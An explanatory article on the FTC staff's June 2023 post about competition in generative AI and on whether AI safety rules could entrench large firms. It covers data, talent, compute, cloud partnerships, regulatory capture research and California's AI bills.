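# The FTC's June 2023 post on generative AI and competition, and its use in the debate over AI safety rules

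## What the FTC post was and what it said about regulation

"Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns" is a blog post that staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published on 29 June 2023. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video. The staff argued that a few companies could come to dominate the field because they control the data, skilled people and computing power that every developer needs.

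FTC staff did not argue in the post that regulating AI would shield those same companies from competition, though some people remember this as a second argument it made. The argument bears directly on AI safety rules, meaning laws that would require developers to test powerful models, report on them, limit them or obtain a licence for them to prevent serious harm.

### The agency, the authors and the legal weight

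The FTC is a federal agency that protects consumers from deception and unfair treatment and tries to keep markets competitive. Its commissioners vote on its formal acts, such as lawsuits, rules and policy statements. In June 2023 its chair was Lina Khan, a longtime advocate of tougher antitrust law and a frequent opponent of the large technology companies. The commissioners oversee several staff offices, including the Bureau of Competition, which investigates mergers and business practices, and the Office of Technology, which provides technical expertise.

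Staff in the FTC's Bureau of Competition and Office of Technology wrote the post, according to the original byline, which Competition Policy International kept in its reprint, *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*. Reuters also credited staff on the day of publication, in *US antitrust enforcer says generative AI 'raises competition concerns'* (2023), but called one of the offices the "Bureau of Technology". The staff thanked fifteen contributors by name at the end of the post, and neither Khan nor any other commissioner is among them. The FTC's own page, *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*, was still in the agency's blog archive in August 2026, although the agency has taken down at least three other AI posts by Khan's staff, as Gizmodo reported in *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*.

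The June 2023 post was written by staff, and the commissioners did not vote on it. It therefore ranks well below a statement by the Commission itself, such as the 16-page policy statement on unfair competition issued on 10 November 2022. The commissioners approved that statement by three votes to one, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Federal Trade Commission Announces Expanded Enforcement Authority Under Section 5* (2022). The dissenter, Christine Wilson, compared the policy to Monopoly, complaining that once the FTC had labelled a firm's conduct "facially unfair", it would in effect send the firm straight to jail.

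The post's central legal term, *unfair methods of competition*, comes from the 2022 statement. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans such methods, and the FTC enforces that ban. In 2022 the commissioners took the position, quoted in the National Law Review, that Section 5 "reaches beyond the Sherman and Clayton Acts", the two main US antitrust statutes. On that view, the agency can pursue conduct that those two laws do not cover, but it must still show that a firm did something wrong. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper wrote in their note on the post that a concentrated market, or one that is hard to enter, does not violate Section 5 by itself.

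The post therefore changed nobody's legal obligations, but it showed companies what the agency was watching. The law firm Vinson & Elkins, in *Generating Scrutiny*, called it the FTC's "clearest signal of its intent to scrutinize the emerging AI sector", and added that concerns in a blog post do not mean the agency could win a case in court. The firm noted that in most cases the staff had not explained how the practices they worried about would break the law. Still, the FTC can open an investigation without first meeting any antitrust standard, and responding to one is expensive for companies.

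The post and the debate around it use three more terms from competition law. An *incumbent* is a firm already established in a market or a neighbouring one, so a cloud computing company counts as an incumbent even if it has never released an AI model. A *barrier to entry* is a cost or obstacle that newcomers face and established firms do not, or face less. Economists and lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle must be to qualify. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026), which disputes the alarm over data, reserves the term for "durable impediments" that keep rivals from entering and expanding, and excludes mere costs and advantages. *Foreclosure* means shutting rivals out of a market by denying them inputs or customers. In advice written after the post appeared, the law firm Perkins Coie gave the example of McWane v. FTC, in which a federal court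 condemned an exclusive-dealing arrangement that had foreclosed a company's rivals. The firm added that exclusive deals are often harmless and often help competition.

### Khan's essay and Altman's testimony

Two public statements from May 2023 are background to the post. Both were about regulating AI, but in quite different senses of the word.

On 3 May Khan published an essay in The New York Times, "We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How". *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023) summarises it. Khan wrote that "a handful of powerful businesses control the necessary raw materials" for AI, including cloud services, computing power and large stores of data. She offered two old antitrust suits as models. The government sued IBM in 1969, when the company had about 70% of the computer market, and during the thirteen-year case IBM began to sell its software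 separately from its machines. A second suit, from 1974, ended in a settlement that made AT&T give up its 23 local telephone subsidiaries. Khan credited such cases with decades of innovation and a wave of young firms. She also warned that AI could greatly increase fraud.

Khan's remedy was mostly to enforce existing laws. She promised that the FTC "will vigorously enforce" them "even in this new market", as quoted in *Khan*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, found no "here's how" in the essay beyond a call for vigilance. That is a little unfair given the IBM and AT&T examples, but "regulate" in Khan's title did mean something closer to enforcing existing rules than to writing new ones. The June staff post reads like a longer, more technical version of the essay's sentence about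 raw materials.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for new rules when he testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he suggested in his opening statement "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, and audits by outside experts. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control.

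Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line for licensing should fall. Altman answered that the easiest measure would be the amount of compute, meaning specialised chips and data-centre capacity, that goes into a model. He preferred to define the line by what a model can do, such as help someone create a new biological agent. He wanted a lighter framework for models below the line because he did not want to stop startups, individual researchers or open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and change.

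The worry that such rules might help large companies came up repeatedly at the same hearing. Senator Peter Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman mentioned a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, called the problem *regulatory capture*, meaning regulation steered to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. He described rules that look like action but achieve little, except that "we just keep out the little players".

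Two senators had similar doubts. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, spoke of "the way that rules can enable the big guys to get bigger". Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch, and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a large incumbent, doubted that a new agency was necessary and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest.

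Six weeks before the FTC post, a witness and two senators had already argued publicly that AI rules could entrench large firms. Altman, who was asking for the rules, made the same point more mildly. People who attribute the argument to the FTC may have confused the Senate hearing with the post, since both dealt with AI and corporate power and they came close together. Altman's position later changed. After he returned to the Senate in May 2025, Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, grouped him with executives who urged a hands-off approach, and Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023.

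### The passages that come nearest to a warning

The post does not contain the words "regulation", "licensing" or "safety", and it uses "regulated" once. Three passages touch on government rules or policy, and a reader who saw one of them out of context might take it for a warning about regulation.

The first mention of regulation is in the discussion of data. The FTC staff wrote that newcomers may find it harder than incumbents to assemble large and varied training data, since established companies have collected information from their users for years and built tools for gathering more. They added that this may be especially true in specialised fields or in "domains where data is more highly regulated, such as healthcare or finance". A model with expertise in medicine may need records that are not widely available, and a new company would struggle to get them.

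This remark is the best evidence for the popular version of the post, because if the law restricts who may use patient records, it is part of the reason a newcomer cannot get them. But the rules govern data and long predate generative AI, and the staff did not suggest loosening them. In the next paragraph, they noted that the Commission had brought many actions over companies' handling of data, and argued that control over data may create barriers to entry even where companies collect it responsibly. Vinson & Elkins, whose note is sceptical of the post throughout, also took the remark as a point about which data are hard to collect. The remark is an aside, and it does not apply to a rule requiring developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

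The second passage is about network effects, which arise when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. A company that releases a chatbot early can learn from its users, improve the product and so attract more users, while later rivals fall behind. The staff wrote that, "absent legal or policy intervention", these effects can make a company both more able and more inclined to compete unfairly. Here the staff were warning about a lack of government action, which is the opposite of a warning about regulation.

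The third passage, on chips, has the same logic. The staff wrote that some markets for specialised chips "are—or could be, without appropriate competition policies and antitrust enforcement—highly concentrated". As an example of government intervention that had kept a market more open, they cited the FTC's challenge to Nvidia's $40 billion bid for the chip designer Arm. The agency had argued that the merger would stifle competition in several processor markets, including chips for cloud providers, and Nvidia abandoned the bid in 2022 after the challenge.

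The post argues that skilled engineers must be free to change jobs, and that non-compete clauses, which bar a departing employee from working for a rival, prevent this. A footnote says that a rule on non-competes, which the FTC had proposed in January 2023, "could potentially help to address such concerns". This is the only new regulation the post discusses, and the post presents it as a way to help newcomers compete with incumbents. A second footnote mentions an FTC inquiry into cloud computing providers that might also help. The post closes by promising to use the agency's "full range of tools" against unfair methods of competition.

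The post contains very little about the dangers of AI itself. The staff noted that the makers of open-source image generators had released them with built-in limits on what they would produce, and that malicious users had removed the limits and made non-consensual intimate images. They raised this as a drawback of open-source models, in a passage otherwise hopeful about the models' effect on competition, and drew no conclusion about what the law should require. Earlier, while explaining how developers customise a chatbot, they mentioned that developers can instruct it not to answer "inappropriate or harmful questions". The post does not mention testing before release, audits or a new agency, all of which Altman had proposed to the Senate the month before.

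A summary that says the FTC warned in June 2023 that regulation could entrench the big AI companies therefore adds a claim the post does not make. The omission does not show that the staff rejected the claim. They were antitrust officials writing about business conduct, and they may have thought it outside their subject. One writer at Econlib, a free-market economics site, regarded the calls for AI regulation as an obvious bid by companies to restrict entry to their market, and expected the agency to object in the post. The writer complained that the regulators "do not articulate a single concern" about collusion that government assists.

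## How control of data, talent and computing power could shut out rivals

Developers usually build a generative AI model in stages, and the first is the most expensive. In *pre-training*, a developer trains the model on a vast body of text or images until it becomes broadly competent, for example at completing sentences. In *fine-tuning*, the developer trains it further, on much less material, for a particular job such as answering questions. FTC staff pointed out that fine-tuning can be cheap enough to do on consumer graphics cards, but it requires a pre-trained model. A newcomer without one has to build one, make a deal with a company that owns one, or use a free open-source model. The staff feared that a few incumbents would control the best pre-trained models, because newcomers would struggle to get enough data, skilled people and compute to build their own.

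An incumbent can shut out a newcomer this way only if it has more of some input than the newcomer can obtain and uses that advantage to keep the newcomer out. Merely having the advantage is legal. Vinson & Elkins complained that the FTC staff never explained how an advantage in data, talent or computing power would lead to foreclosure. The complaint is fair for data, since the staff named no way of withholding it from rivals, but they at least sketched a mechanism for talent and computing power.

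### Data

The FTC staff argued that incumbents hold years of information about their own users and have better tools for collecting more. *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market by Korinek and Vipra (2024), describes how a company could use such data to exclude rivals, by training its models on material from its own platform and stopping other developers from collecting it. Google trains on data from YouTube, Meta on data from Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk's company xAI on posts from X. Companies rich in data have been restricting the automated crawlers that other developers use, and so have many publishers. By one count that Korinek and Vipra cite, 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers. These restrictions hurt latecomers more than companies that already have a copy of the material.

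In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Abbott and Marar (2025) argue that a lack of data doesn't really keep new firms out. A newcomer can scrape the public web, license copyrighted works, buy from data brokers or download free collections such as Common Crawl, which covers 50 billion web pages. It can also train partly on *synthetic data*, which a computer generates to resemble real data, although relying on it too heavily makes a model worse. Beyond a certain point, more data helps less and less, and having the right data matters more than having a lot. For example, Abbott and Marar say a face-recognition system for a large American city will work better after training on 100,000 varied faces than on a million faces of a single race or gender.

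Their best evidence is that the companies with the most data did not win the chatbot market. In January 2025 ChatGPT had a 59.5% share and Google's Gemini had 13.5%, despite the data Google had gathered from its search engine and other products. Manne, Auer and colleagues had made the same point to the Justice Department in July 2024, in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*.

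The two sides disagree partly because they define "barrier" differently. Abbott and Marar count an entry cost as a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than the remedy for it would. By that definition, hardly anything is a barrier until someone has compared it with a specific remedy, whereas the FTC staff meant that newcomers would have a harder time entering the market. The evidence so far favors Abbott and Marar, because a shortage of user data did not stop OpenAI or Anthropic. But OpenAI received about $14 billion from Microsoft, and Anthropic received billions of dollars from Amazon along with access to its chips and cloud storage. Their success shows that a startup can compete with Google without Google's data, though it may still need some large company's money and computers.

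### Talent

Few engineers can build generative AI models, and the FTC's staff worried that powerful companies would use non-compete clauses to keep them from joining rivals. That is why the staff were interested in the agency's proposed rule on such clauses.

The rule never took effect. The commissioners approved a ban on nearly all non-competes on 23 April 2024, to start that September, according to J. J. Keller's *Federal Trade Commission takes steps to vacate noncompete rule*. In August a federal court in Texas held the ban unlawful because the FTC had no authority to issue it. On 5 September 2025, under a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he objected that the rule would have voided thirty million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. The agency now plans to challenge non-competes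 case by case, according to *FTC Shifts Approach to Non-Compete Enforcement*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The rule's defeat probably mattered less in AI than in other industries, since California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, already refuses to enforce most non-competes.

The large companies also secured scarce engineers by hiring a startup's leaders and much of its staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the employees of Inflection AI, and paid the startup $650 million in a licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept that June, and Google did so with Character.AI in August. Lawyers at Proskauer wrote in July 2025 that the Justice Department was investigating whether Google had designed its deal to avoid a merger review.

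In these cases the engineers moved freely, as the FTC staff had wanted, but they moved from startups to incumbents. Korinek and Vipra attribute this to researchers' preference for employers with enough compute for cutting-edge work, which means a newcomer often has to pay a premium to hire people away from the market leaders. A ban on non-competes would not have removed that disadvantage.

### Compute

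The staff noted that newcomers typically rent compute from cloud companies, and that only a few companies offer it. They added that a rush for AI chips had led the big providers to ration them. Training costs have since risen steeply. Korinek and Vipra quote an estimate that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost about $130 million. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

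Cloud companies also sell their own AI, so a startup may have to buy computing power, its largest expense, from a competitor. FTC staff warned that such a supplier could favour itself and its partners over new entrants.

In a hypothetical example, a lab spends $100 million a year, including $70 million on compute rented from a cloud company that also sells AI models. If the cloud company adds a 20% surcharge, the lab's compute bill rises by $14 million and its total costs rise by 14% (compute's 70% share of costs times the 20% surcharge), to $114 million. If the lab's revenue is $110 million, its $10 million profit becomes a $4 million loss. The surcharge would not put the cloud company's own AI division at the same disadvantage, because any fee the division paid would stay within the company.

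Whether the surcharge drives the lab out of business depends on the lab's alternatives. Suppose another cloud company offers the old price and moving there costs $10 million. If the lab moves, it recovers the cost in under nine months, and the first company loses a customer. But if the other cloud companies have no spare capacity, or a contract ties the lab to its supplier, the lab has to pay the surcharge.

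A discount can have the same effect as a surcharge. Suppose two labs have the same costs, and the cloud company takes 20% off the compute bill of the one it favours. That lab then spends $86 million a year, while the other still spends $100 million, about 16% more.

### What the cloud partnerships contained

FTC staff published evidence on these conditions in January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The agency had used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to demand information from Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google.

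The contracts required the AI developers to spend a large portion of this money on the investor's own cloud services. Anthropic, for instance, reportedly agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. In return, the developers got discounted compute, like the favoured lab in the example. Some agreements also restricted their dealings with other cloud companies, and Microsoft was publicly OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

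Internal documents showed that chips had been scarce. One cloud company complained that a few large customers on steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its supply. In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of capacity but could not commit to long contracts. The staff did not know whether that had changed since.

Moving to another supplier was slow as well. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still doing so 17 months later. Chips also make switching harder. Many developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, software that works only with those chips. Amazon and Google rent out their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a lab that builds on those chips must replace them if it switches clouds.

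The cloud companies also learned a lot about their partners. At least one saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. A company in the study described the risk of a cloud partner "cloning" a developer's research.

This evidence partly answers Vinson & Elkins, who had argued that strong competition among cloud companies made foreclosure hard to imagine. It shows that suppliers have few rivals and that customers cannot easily leave, but not that any supplier used its position to shut out a competitor. The chip shortage alone could explain the startups' difficulties, and the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. By then the UK's competition authority had closed its inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and the two Anthropic partnerships. The partnerships also gave OpenAI and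 Anthropic the means to challenge Google, so it is hard to describe them as foreclosure.

Ferguson, then still an ordinary commissioner, voted to publish the study but objected to its section on possible effects. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He shared the underlying worry, however, and wrote that the FTC must be "a vigilant competition watchman" and ensure that large technology companies do not control AI innovators to blunt the threat those innovators pose.

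### Tying, exclusive deals and acquisitions

The rest of the FTC staff's list, tying and bundling, is familiar from older antitrust cases. A company that *ties* two products sells one only to customers who also buy the other, and a company that *bundles* them offers them as a package. The staff worried that incumbents would attach AI to software people already use, making a rival's separate chatbot less valuable to those users. Microsoft and Google have since built generative AI into Office, Gmail and Google's document editor. Vinson & Elkins replied that bundling often cuts costs and makes products work better together, which the staff had not mentioned. Bundling also has not made Microsoft's Copilot the leading chatbot. Microsoft could promote Copilot to an enormous base of existing customers, yet ChatGPT had about four times its market share in January 2025, according to Abbott and Marar's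 figures.

*Exclusive dealing* means requiring a customer or partner not to deal with competitors. The staff were thinking mainly of cloud companies and other large incumbents, but a successful startup can also demand exclusivity. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI insisted in October 2024 that its new investors, including Nvidia, agree not to fund its rivals.

The staff also raised a problem with *APIs*, which let one company's software use another company's model. The owner of a leading model may sell access to businesses that compete with its own products, and could set the terms to protect those products. Korinek and Vipra point to a related problem, where the owner favours some customers over others. OpenAI gave certain companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, and this put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage.

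The staff described how an incumbent could buy an important application and cut off rivals' access to it, or buy a young competitor to avoid competing with it. The Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals had nearly the same effect as buying a young competitor, but without a formal purchase. In October 2026, the Justice Department was reviewing a more conventional deal, Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face, as reported by Hess (2026) in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*. The price was $13 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. Abbott and Marar had cited the site, with its more than 300,000 models, as one reason developers can easily switch between models. The deal gives the leading seller of AI chips control of that site.

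The FTC staff wrote that network effects would make all of this conduct more damaging, and that customers may come to depend on one platform, especially if a cloud company charges them heavily to move their data out. Korinek and Vipra think network effects are much weaker in generative AI than in social media, because a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when someone else joins and user data is not the main source of improvement in the models. They are more concerned about a feedback loop that the FTC staff did not discuss, in which a lab with the best AI can use it to write code and do research for its next model, and so pull further ahead.

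### Open models and the state of competition

The staff saw open-source models as a possible counterweight to the incumbents. They pointed to image generation, where open-source models spread quickly after companies released impressive closed ones in 2022. The open models soon surpassed the closed ones, and people could adapt them with small datasets and ordinary hardware. The staff thought open models might "open up the playing field" elsewhere too, provided they became as good as proprietary ones.

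FTC staff also warned of a tactic they called "open first, closed later", in which a company gives its technology away to attract customers and collect data, then closes it once the customers depend on it. Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, show why a company might start out open. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving a model away. According to Korinek and Vipra, it was also late to the field, and its first Llama, in February 2023, was too far behind the best models to have much impact unless it was open. Neither reason would stop Meta from keeping a future model closed if it could sell it. The tactic is limited because a company that withholds its next model still cannot take back the ones people have already downloaded.

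The staff made no firm prediction about whether a few companies would come to dominate the models themselves. They wrote that much would depend on how public models compared in quality with private ones. Early signs pointed to concentration. In the first draft of their paper, from September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead and OpenAI had most of the business. By November 2024 they saw "fierce competition". Sixteen labs had produced models better than the original GPT-4. People comparing answers from the two highest-ranked models would prefer the leader's only about 55% of the time. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, and OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months.

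Korinek and Vipra still saw a danger because each generation of models costs far more than the one before. Unless revenue grows as quickly, the market will have room for fewer and fewer labs. Melissa Holyoak, an FTC commissioner who had joined Ferguson's dissent, took a similar view in June 2025, Swift (2025) reports in *US enforcers 'vigilant' for anticompetitive 'clouds' in AI future, FTC's Holyoak says*. She called the field "a competition enthusiast's paradise" but saw "gray clouds" in its high fixed costs, economies of scale and network effects. If investors became less willing to put in billions of dollars, she said, labs would come under pressure to merge. Her concerns overlap heavily with those in the 2023 post, although she insisted that the FTC should not try to decide how many competitors the market ought to have.

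By November 2024, open models had come close to the best closed ones. Meta was among the ten highest-ranked developers with Llama 3.1, and on the scores that Korinek and Vipra give, people would have preferred the top model's answers to Llama's about 60% of the time. In March 2025, Abbott and Marar described a free model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek that performed comparably to OpenAI's and had cost much less to train. These models are evidence against the FTC staff's fear that incumbents would keep the best pre-trained models to themselves. A newcomer could start from a free model not far behind the leaders and avoid most of the cost of pre-training.

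The staff's worry about chips has held up much better. In early 2024 Nvidia had an estimated 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres. By November 2026 it supplied about three-fifths of all AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The later figure also counts other kinds of chip, such as those Google designs for itself, so the two figures do not show a collapse in Nvidia's share. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, still described the company as dominant in high-end chips for data centres. A newcomer that uses a free, open model still needs chips to run it. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, reported that Nvidia's hold on the market for running models was growing in June 2026.

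## How AI safety rules could protect large firms, and when they do not

Three months after the FTC post, Vipra and Korinek warned in the first version of *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023) that AI companies might lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. Such rules could strengthen an existing barrier, for example by limiting computing power, or create a new one, such as a safety standard. People sometimes credit this argument to the FTC.

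The argument that safety rules protect large firms depends on compliance being largely a *fixed cost*, one that barely changes with a company's size. A developer that must write safety procedures, test its models and answer a regulator's questions needs much the same staff whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A large company can spread that cost over far more sales. Vipra and Korinek concluded that a heavier compliance burden can entrench monopolies.

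Vipra and Korinek were wary of companies that asked for rules. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had held up the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as a template for regulating AI. Some analysts believed that the GDPR had helped the largest technology companies, which could comply more easily than small ones, and that Google wanted the same in AI. OpenAI's researchers had suggested restricting the use of large amounts of compute. Vipra and Korinek wrote that established companies would find such rules easier to meet, whatever the intentions behind them.

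Large firms can also gain by weakening a rule or having it applied to other companies. Google and Microsoft pressed the EU to regulate companies that build products on general-purpose models instead of the companies that make the models. That would have shifted compliance costs from model makers to their customers, many of which are much smaller.

Vipra and Korinek still wanted regulation. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards monopoly, and thought the producers might need to be regulated like public utilities, with standards for safety, privacy and reliability. They advised regulators to weigh safety against market concentration for themselves.

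### A fixed cost and a size threshold

Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with $50 million in revenue, and 0.05% for a firm with $10 billion. If both had a 10% profit margin before the rule, the small firm now makes no profit, while the large firm's margin falls to 9.95%. The large firm might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety, because losing a competitor could be worth more to it than $5 million a year.

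If the rule exempts every firm with less than $500 million in revenue, the small firm pays nothing and the large one still pays its $5 million. That is only 0.05% of the large firm's revenue, so the rule favours the small firm slightly, and the exemption mainly removes the disadvantage the small firm would have had without it.

The threshold also means that a firm takes on the whole cost at once when its revenue reaches $500 million, but by then $5 million is only 1% of its revenue. Raising the threshold makes the cost a smaller share of revenue for firms that reach it, and leaves more developers outside the rule.

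An AI lab may raise billions of dollars before it sells much, so its compliance costs are better compared with its training costs than with its revenue. The same $5 million is 5% of the cost of a $100 million training run and 0.5% of the cost of a $1 billion run, the scale that Amodei described in April 2024. A lab that can raise $1 billion for training can probably raise another $5 million. If compliance cost hundreds of millions, the fixed-cost argument would apply to well-funded labs too.

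### Licensing, testing, liability and limits on open models

Licensing, which Altman proposed to the Senate, causes delay as well as expense. A startup that spends $50 million a year and has one product would spend $25 million before its first sale if it had to wait six months for a licence, while a large company would go on selling the products it already has. The licensing agency also decides who may enter the market, which gives incumbents a strong reason to lobby it. A threshold based on compute exempts most startups, but not one that wants to train a model as large as the incumbents' own, which is the kind of startup they have most reason to fear.

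Testing requirements harm newcomers less if developers can release a model after testing it, without waiting for permission. The cost is still partly fixed, because testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs about the same whether it has few users or many. A government could reduce the burden by running the tests itself or paying for them.

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. A company with more users will usually cause more harm and face more claims, so the cost rises with size. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, the former czar, prefers product liability to a system of approvals. Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability also has fixed costs, so a lawsuit that Google would hardly notice could bankrupt a startup. A company with few assets cannot pay for a catastrophe,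 so the threat of a suit does little to deter it from causing one.

Limits on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, affect startups mainly as users. If the law stops a developer from releasing a model, a startup that would have built on it loses a way to avoid the cost of pre-training and may have to buy access from a closed lab that competes with it. Exempting the startup from the law's duties because of its size does not prevent this. An outright ban on open-weight models is therefore more likely to protect incumbents than a testing duty with a threshold.

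### What researchers know about capture

Much lobbying happens in private, which makes regulatory capture hard to measure. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, relied mainly on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They define capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest.

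Most of the experts worried that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted this was happening. An executive at one think tank said that AI developers were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not succeeded commercially. That reason is now out of date, since by July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. An economist at a think tank said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs, the same point about training costs as in the example above.

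A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it then spends nothing extra while its competitors have to meet the same standard. The company would gain this advantage even if every required practice were sensible.

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a developer of such models. The interviews show which dangers informed people took seriously in early 2024, before the US had enforced any rules of this kind, but not how often capture happens or what a particular rule would do to competition. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of companies that complain of capture when doing so serves their own interests, and gave the venture capital firm Andreessen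 Horowitz as one example.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf is more worried about safety rules in particular, arguing that the field has "enormous potential" for capture. The paper describes the harms that captured safety rules would probably cause and criticises several proposed remedies. This potential is a reason to look closely at who drafts a safety rule, but it does not show that companies have captured any given law.

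More recent evidence again points towards companies resisting regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) marked 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. People use those arguments to oppose rules, not to demand strict ones. The count depends on what journalists chose to cover and on a broad definition of capture that includes evading existing law. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

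### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take safety precautions. Its main threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis, was training that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill's supporters said in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the vast majority of AI startups would have few or no new duties, and that a developer could still release a covered model openly after testing it and reasonably judging the risk.

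Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the California bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), which suggests they did not expect it to shut out their rivals. Andreessen Horowitz also lobbied against it, and Michigan Public (2024) reported that opponents said it would stifle the growth of early-stage companies. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

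Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic worked on amendments that softened the bill, including one making clear that a company would be punished only if its model harmed the public, but declined to endorse the result outright. In a letter to the governor quoted by The Verge, however, Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk backed the bill, calling the decision a "tough call".

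Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is good evidence that they did not expect to benefit from it on balance. It is weaker evidence about the bill's effect on startups. A rule can cost a large company money and still hurt a small one more, and a large company that expects to beat its smaller rivals anyway has no need to bear that cost. The best reason to think SB 1047 would have spared most startups is its $100 million threshold, since few of them spend that much training a single model.

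Governor Gavin Newsom objected to that threshold when he vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Governor of California, 2024), he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". The objection is reasonable on safety grounds, but acting on it would bring back the competition problem, because a rule that covers every dangerous model, however cheap, also covers small developers, who are least able to pay for compliance.

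California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, bases developers' duties on revenue as well as compute. According to the California State Assembly, the full duties apply to developers that use an extraordinarily large amount of compute and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks (those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) and a transparency report for each model they release. Developers that meet only the compute threshold must publish a simpler report.

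SB 53's design helps startups that train a huge model before they have much revenue, which a compute threshold alone would not do. The law also costs little to comply with, because it requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks, if they do, but sets no standard they must meet. It probably protects incumbents very little, partly because it requires so little of any developer. For the same reason, it does less for safety than a law that made developers pass a test.

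### The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 revived the argument about entrenchment in a stronger form. The model came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

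On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), as the letter is titled, argues that open models let startups build on advanced AI without training it from scratch and create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer cannot control a model after releasing it and others can modify it in ways that are hard to trace.

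Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, though both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia gains from every new model that needs its chips, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls.

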